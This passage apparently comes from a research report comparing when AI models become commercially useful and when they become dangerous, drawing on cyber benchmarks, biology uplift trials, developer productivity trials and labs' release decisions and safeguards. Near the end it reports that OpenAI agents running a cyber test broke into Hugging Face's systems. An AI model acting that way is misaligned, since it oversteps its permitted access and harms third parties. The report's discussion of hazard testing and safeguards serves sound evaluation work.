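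The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error matters because gaining initial access is part of an attack. The perfect record of 12 successes in 12 attempts is also limited evidence. At the 95% confidence level, it rules out only a true success rate below about 78%, and only on this network.

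Other tests show that the newest models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which sets security objectives on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, including planning and recovery from failed steps, the average score rose from 27% to 59%.

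The next table puts these results beside METR's software figures for the same models.

| Model | Software task horizon (50%) | AISI network tests | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | The Last Ones: 16 of 32 steps on average | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | near METR's 16-hour limit | The Last Ones: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to over 270 hours | Zero Energy: no successes | 27% |
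| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs | 59% |

The two abilities seem to rise together, as they would if they relied on the same skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly regards hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. However, part of this correlation arises because METR's software tasks include cybersecurity.

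AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is close enough to METR's 3.6 months that the difference could come from the choice of tasks, models and dates, so neither kind of skill is clearly improving faster than the other.

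### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it are separate cybersecurity skills. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the program do something it should not. An attacker needs both skills, while the program's owner often needs only the first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion for each skill.

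To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

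No benchmark for finding flaws in source code had room left to measure improvement, so Epoch AI turned to real vulnerability records. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious recorded flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase may reflect more searching rather than a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to organizations that used the model to secure their software.

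Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The code library curl had been heavily audited and had reportedly been through several AI scanners. Its maintainers got one report of a low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

So models probably became useful for finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. It is unclear when they became useful for this, partly because recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch's index can't be used to date it either, since only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence.

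The jump in the ability to exploit flaws also helped defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked the severity of flaws better, which saves people time. The cost of checking a model's work often makes it too expensive for a firm to use, so an increase in hazardous skill can make the model worth deploying.

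### Freelance projects and code that a maintainer would accept

AI models score much lower on broader tests of paid work than on the latest network tests. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. A project counts as a success if judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in the original paper succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

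In the invented cost table earlier, a model needed a 35% success rate to be worth using for a firm whose checks caught every error, and 54% if the checks missed one error in ten. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 would be above the first threshold but below the second. At 2.5%, no firm in the table would have used a model. The index therefore suggests that models became worth using for some clients during 2026, but the date depends on how well each client can judge the finished work.

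FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, takes a similar approach to software. A model succeeds if the person who maintains a project would accept its change into the project's code. Passing automatic tests may not be enough, because the maintainer has to keep working with the code afterwards. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

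An exploit doesn't have to meet this standard. It has to work, but nobody has to read it, extend it or maintain it for years. Part of the gap between a perfect score on Zero Energy and 49.1% on FrontierCode comes from this difference in what users want, and that part would remain even if the two tasks required the same technical skill. The gap therefore matters to anyone deciding when to deploy a model, but it is weak evidence about whether hacking is easier than programming.

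### Laboratory questions

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), one of the best-known tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, also tests useful knowledge. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. An answer scores only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025.

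The experts got nearly four in five questions wrong, partly because the marking was strict. They may fail less often in a laboratory, where they can look at the cells, run a control and ask a colleague. But the model was marked the same way and got about twice as many questions right.

ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 collection of biology tests called *LAB-Bench*, covers everyday biology rather than viruses. Each question presents a laboratory procedure with a mistake in it, and the model has to say how to fix the result. This takes much the same skill as troubleshooting work with viruses, since a vaccine researcher with a failed culture may need the same advice as someone trying to grow a pathogen.

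By April 2025, a model could troubleshoot virology problems on a written test better than most specialists, which made it potentially valuable to them and potentially dangerous if others used it. Whether it crossed the threshold for usefulness or for danger depends on whether the user already had the materials and laboratory skill to act on a good answer. No written test measures how much a model helps someone who lacks them.

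### Research on AI itself

In AI research, the same skill is both useful and hazardous, because a model that saves a laboratory time also speeds up the development of more capable models. METR's software tasks include machine-learning work, so the growth in time horizons is partly evidence that models can do more of a laboratory's engineering.

Research also takes judgement, and the models were weaker at that. Besides failing to design a useful evaluation for METR, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers can train models by rewarding successful attempts when a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

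Internal figures from OpenAI also suggest slower progress than the benchmarks do. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that models could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected from METR's trend.

This evidence does not settle whether any company has crossed its threshold for automated research. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Doubling the pace is one of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold, so models could help the company reach it while still doing badly on tests of judgement.

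### Best results and consistent ones

Evaluators of hazards usually try to measure the most a model can do under good conditions, which affects how they score tests as well as whether they switch off safeguards. Some results in Epoch's cyber index came from single attempts, but OpenAI counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass such a test about 81% of the time.

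A business deploying a model needs to know its floor, meaning how well it performs on an ordinary day with an awkwardly worded request. A model's floor and ceiling can differ widely in the same set of results. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 tried each of 507 business tasks 20 times and succeeded in 46% of its attempts. It completed 430 of the tasks at least once, a ceiling of about 85%, but only 44 every time, a floor of about 9%.

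An evaluator would have had good reason to report the 85% if those tasks had been hazardous, but a company that could not afford to check each result should have planned around the 9%.

A model's best performance on a hazardous task can also be close to its reliable performance. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones showed that an attack was possible. GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy is closer to what a deployer would ask for, and a company choosing a model to test its own defences could reasonably treat it as evidence of reliability. Astra seems to have become reliable at a hazardous task before it became reliable at much ordinary office work.

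### Dating a threshold from a score

Whether benchmarks of useful work or of hazardous capability reach their maximum scores first depends on how hard the test makers made them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in a browser, and the model starts with a description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, the same model would presumably have scored lower, and the benchmark would have been saturated later. No score on either test marks the point at which a practitioner would deploy the model or an evaluator would call it dangerous.

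Scores also appear later than the abilities they measure. AISI published its evidence three months after OpenAI announced that it believed GPT-6 Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. The Zero Energy results narrow down the date better than the publication date does. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded at least once, so the ability arrived between those two models. Tests of useful work have the same problem. The Remote Labor Index has existed only since October 2025, so it would not have recorded an earlier model that could do a tenth of its projects.

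Benchmarks also mostly test a model working alone, but how much a model helps depends on the person using it. If a mediocre model gives a biologist ten answers and one is wrong, she can spot the error and use the other nine, so the model is still valuable to her. A novice, by contrast, may contaminate the culture even with excellent instructions. Measuring how much a model helps requires comparing people who do the same task with and without it.

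## Randomized trials of useful and harmful assistance

A randomized trial of uplift measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Participants are assigned by chance to work with or without the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Such trials are the closest thing to a common measure of usefulness and danger. Employers want to know how much uplift a model gives their staff, and AI companies set most of their biological thresholds by how much uplift it gives would-be attackers.

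The same result can still have different implications for usefulness and danger. Saving each of a firm's thousand programmers 5% of their time would be valuable, but a 5% relative increase in a novice's one-in-a-million chance of making a weapon would change almost nothing. The average effect also matters most to the firm, whereas danger may depend on what a few unusually able people can do, and a trial with a hundred participants may include none of them.

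### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. For AI help, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

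Because METR randomized tasks rather than people, it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same person's work without it, which helps when there are only 16 people. The outcome was

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time. METR found an S of +0.19. In other words, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks that chance assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and METR corrected for this.

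AI slowed the developers down, although they and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted it would save time. A task that takes an hour without AI would take 46 minutes with it according to the developers' forecasts, about 37 according to the experts', and 71 according to the measured effect. After the study, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

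That mistake matters for dating when AI became useful. These developers' judgement would put the date before the trial, but the trial measured no gain in speed. Their judgement may still have been reasonable, since some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. But they thought AI saved them time when it actually slowed them down.

Companies have used similar estimates to judge danger. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it surveyed its own staff as one check on whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic would treat the result as reassuring if fewer than half of them thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None of the four people surveyed thought it could replace one. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated the model's help, as METR's developers did,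 the survey was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger.

METR's screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. That time was hard to make up because the developers were experts who already knew the code and could have done the work themselves. Becker and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could save a lot of time.

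A much larger randomized trial, summarized in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), found that AI assistance did raise productivity, by 26% on average, among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The two trials are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that models became useful to inexperienced programmers first.

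The 26% deserves some caution because the researchers measured output rather than time on tasks fixed in advance. A developer can raise measured output by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. More output can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted into May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. The larger trial is also a poor guide to delegated use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the trial tested earlier tools that complete code or answer questions, rather than agents.

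### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. The two estimates in METR (2026) suggest a gain, but neither is statistically significant.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
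| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes the true time savings were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept working without it.

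Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 20% of her time overall. If she keeps two of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If she keeps out all four, it falls to zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found an average saving of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial benefit. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they held back from the experiment probably would have raised the average.

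The hours developers recorded for a task had also become harder to interpret, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. The trial design assumes that a person does one task at a time and will accept doing it without AI. Both assumptions fail as people begin to delegate to AI, so this kind of trial works worst just when AI is becoming useful. Refusing to work without AI is some evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence than a measured gain, because the developers in the first trial liked AI too.

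METR plans alternatives, including shorter and more intensive experiments. In the meantime, estimates for AI companies depend on observation. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusions. Doubling each researcher's output also might not double the pace of progress, which depends on computing power too.

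### Novices in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial of hazardous assistance also took place in 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques that scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters off. All participants had four hours of training in using models before they learned which group they were in.

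Participants had up to 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. There were three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot copy itself unaided. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The figures for single tasks below are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

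| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded without |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. Only four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have done better than the other.

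The secondary results lean towards a small benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it should count for less than the main outcome.

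The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, because fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. They had planned for about 19% to finish without models and 40% with them. With so few finishing in either group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds from a 6.6% success rate would raise it to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of novices who finished. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster had expected such an effect, with a 27% success rate with models.

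The results also bear on the argument that harms requiring many steps are unlikely because every step has to work. In the group without models, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells successfully. If success at these two tasks had been independent, about 2% would have completed everything, but the actual figure was three times that because some people were good at laboratory work in general. Multiplying average success rates therefore understates what the most capable novices can do, and they matter most for danger.

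Models helped much more with some tasks than others. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, so participants asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

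The trial was easier than making a weapon in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one project. The virus was also easier to make than influenza. But participants had to work alone, could not study between sessions and had only eight weeks. A real group could take longer, recruit somebody with experience or connect models to better tools. These differences do not obviously cancel out, so 5.2% is not an estimate of anyone's chance of making a weapon. The comparison between groups is more informative than either group's success rate.

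### Written and computer-based biology

Trials that test planning rather than laboratory work have found much larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans written with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

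A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so models may have gone from no measurable help with written plans to substantial help in about two years. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because making a weapon also takes hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, which the trials leave out. Its own laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift, but it had only eight participants, and the tasks were basic enough that nearly everyone did well.

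Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. They report this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, not of the accuracy rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%.

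The study was small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 others did coding problems. The models usually helped, but on a long virology problem for which the researchers gave all the novices the key scientific paper, those with models did no better than those without. This is probably because, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, much of the usual benefit comes from finding the right source.

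AISI has found uplift of a similar size on written protocols. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI tested feasibility in a laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a grader's opinion. Writing a feasible protocol is still easier than carrying it out, as Active Site's novices found.

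### Tests with 2026 models

Active Site intends to repeat its trial but does not seem to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Most of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns plans and designs rather than laboratory work.

*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that participants in a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes. The average had been 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. A difference of one mistake may be noise, since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, but the drop to 4.3 looks more like progress. Even so, no participant produced a complete protocol.

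Anthropic then tested Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, with five teams of non-experts who planned catastrophic biological attacks. The teams rated their own uplift as moderate to high at most stages, but lower for acquiring materials and for production. Every plan still had critical gaps. METR's study of developers has shown that self-reported uplift is unreliable.

Anthropic asked pairs of one biologist and one person skilled at using AI to design a way to protect rice from an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. Experts estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the pairs did it in 16 hours. Anthropic treated this result as its strongest single sign that the model might help people make novel weapons, so the same result counted as evidence of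 both usefulness and danger.

In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs. Neither exercise had a comparison group without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate. Both suggest that a model can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a trained biologist lacks, but not that it can turn a beginner into a biologist.

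### Why the trials and benchmarks disagreed

By mid-2025, benchmarks suggested that models were near or past the thresholds for both commercial usefulness and danger. OpenAI's o3 had outscored virologists at troubleshooting, and METR had found that models could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. But in METR's developer trial, AI slowed developers down on tasks of about that length, a tension that METR (2025) acknowledged.

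The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, because the benchmarks and the trials used models of the same generation. Active Site's participants could use o3 itself. However, the trials may no longer describe what current models can do. In METR's second trial, the estimate for returning developers moved from a 19% loss to an 18% gain in under a year. The intervals overlap and the developers had also gained experience, so better models may not explain all of the change, but the old slowdown is a poor guide to 2026.

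Lack of practice is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence on it is mixed. Only 44% of METR's developers had used Cursor before, yet the developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. In Active Site's trial, people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though this is weak evidence because people who are struggling may ask for more help. In favor of the explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with models scored 25%, so those novices had access to better answers than the ones they gave.

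In a post published by METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's authors also suspects that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because users take time to learn and other people take months to build tools around a model. More training would probably help, but it may not close the gap quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic still found that getting the most scientific help from models was difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with a lot of experience using them.

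The best explanation seems to be that the benchmarks measured the models accurately but left out much of the work. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents could often write the core of a change to their developers' projects, but without the required documentation and tests, which someone then had to add. The benchmarks left out even more of the laboratory work, because a person had to handle the cells and recognize when something had gone wrong. A model's high score on a written test therefore did little to predict how much a beginner would gain from using it.

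If so, the gap should close faster in software. As developers delegate whole tasks to agents, the result depends less on the user's skill and more on what the model can do alone, which is what benchmarks measure. In a laboratory, a novice's skill still limits the result unless automated equipment does the manual work. The evidence so far is consistent with this, since experienced programmers were probably benefiting by early 2026, but no gain has been demonstrated for novices across a whole laboratory workflow.

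That order comes from comparing useful software work with hazardous biology, so it doesn't show which threshold comes first within biology. A fairer test would give the same models to working biologists and to novices, and measure how both groups perform in the laboratory. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in original research. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial, and the results came out almost six months after the last session.

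## What developers flagged and when they released

A developer has to decide whether to sell a new model without waiting for a trial like Active Site's. It runs its own tests, chooses safeguards and announces a release, usually with a danger rating. These announcements show how many days passed between a developer's first warning about a model and the model's release.

The count is biased towards danger coming first, because developers normally rate a model before customers can use it. The rating would come on or before the release date even if customers had been delegating similar work to the previous model for a year. Release decisions are better evidence of how long developers took to prepare safeguards and which functions they held back.

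| Model | Hazard | Developer's statement | First warning | Release | Gap in days | Limits at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | fake news, impersonation, spam | informal warning | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 (full model) | 264 | smaller versions first |
| Claude Opus 4 | biological and similar weapons | precautionary flag | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | filters on weapons topics, tighter security |
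| ChatGPT agent | biological weapons | precautionary flag | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 | refusals, monitoring, account bans |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | cyberattacks | precautionary flag (High) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | riskier work for vetted users |
| Claude Mythos Preview | cyberattacks | informal warning | April 2026 | April 2026 (restricted) | 0 | selected organizations only |
| Claude Fable 5 | cyberattacks | informal warning about its class | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about two months | some requests go to a weaker model |
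| GPT-6 Astra | cyberattacks | precautionary flag, then confirmed crossing (Critical) | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (limited) | 27 | most exploit writing blocked |
| GPT-6 Cyber | cyberattacks | confirmed crossing (Critical) | 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 (restricted) | 0 | selected customers only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | cyberattacks, biology | safeguards, but no cyber threshold | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 | Fable for everyone, Mythos by application |

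### A warning before there was a market

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, on 14 February 2019. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model because people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a small version at once and three larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full model on 5 November. By then, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

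This is the clearest case of a danger warning before commercial use. OpenAI opened its first commercial service for language models in June 2020, 16 months after the warning. But no company had written danger thresholds yet, so OpenAI based the warning on an argument about what people might do with the model. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating. The case is weak evidence on whether models become able to cause severe harm before they become useful.

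GPT-2 also has the longest gap in the table, although it was by far the weakest model. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because nobody was paying for language models then. By 2026, delaying a leading model by a few weeks meant losing sales and giving competitors an opening. The length of a gap therefore probably depends on commercial pressure as well as on how dangerous the developer thinks the model is.

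### Biology safeguards on launch day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards to prevent it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology.

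Both gaps are zero because each developer announced the flag and the release together, but work on the safeguards had started earlier. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had described its preparations for High biology models in June 2025, about a month before it released ChatGPT agent. That warning doesn't count towards the agent's gap because it concerned OpenAI's upcoming models in general.

OpenAI's biology flag was still precautionary more than a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, gives results from four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. For each test, OpenAI set a threshold based on how well experts did. Astra often refuses to answer questions about hazardous biology, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on what the model knows by counting every refusal as a success.

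| Test | Expert-based line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. Its result on the third test in the table depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI said laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion.

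OpenAI went from a precautionary flag to a confirmed crossing in 25 days in cybersecurity, but had not confirmed one in biology after almost 14 months. The difference probably comes from the tests. An evaluator can give a model a copy of a browser and know within days whether the model broke in, but a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months and may still be inconclusive. Biology flags may therefore stay precautionary for years, whether or not the models are dangerous.

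The results were clearer on the four newer tests for Critical biology, which involve predicting how proteins and viruses behave. Astra fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on all four, even in a version trained not to refuse. However, the company calls those thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set.

### Selling one model in two versions

According to OpenAI, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. OpenAI chose this rating as a precaution because the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

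OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) describes its models' progress from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or even days. The company presented this as both an opportunity for defenders and a source of new risks. Programmers could by then delegate substantial work, so in software OpenAI probably flagged the risks at about the time delegated use began, or slightly after.

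The same announcement introduced a programme of staged access, which means giving a model, or its riskier functions, to vetted users before or instead of the public. Other users got the model with stricter safeguards.

In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organizations use the model to secure their own software. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A government order interrupted sales for almost three weeks that month.

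The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are hard to interpret. The two models are different, so ordinary development may account for part of the time. Anthropic also has no cyber threshold, so its April statement was formally neither a precautionary flag nor a confirmed crossing. Keeping a finished model off the market was still costly, and it is better evidence of concern than a rating alone.

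Anthropic no longer needed an interval between restricted and general release when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Splitting a model like this lets most customers use it right away, including all those whose work has nothing to do with hacking or pathogens. But the general release is safe only if the safeguards hold. An attacker who gets past them can immediately use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organizations.

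### How OpenAI paused work on Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity and biology. It could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but in tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself, so OpenAI placed it below Critical.

Over a few days in early August, internal tests of Astra showed a large improvement in programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it published the warning the next day.

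OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day. These requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and better protection against theft of the model. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use inside the company. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs had yet to move to the more secure systems.

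OpenAI agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks. The halt included some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. Fortune (2026) called the halt the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

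Fortune linked the pause to Astra's rating and reported that OpenAI had already determined that the model posed a Critical risk. But in its own statement of 18 August, OpenAI mentioned only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. If Fortune is right, OpenAI confirmed the crossing at least two weeks before 1 September. OpenAI also said it stopped work in its research clusters immediately after the break-in. The accident therefore seems to have caused the two-week halt in training, while the danger threshold caused the extra restrictions on Astra.

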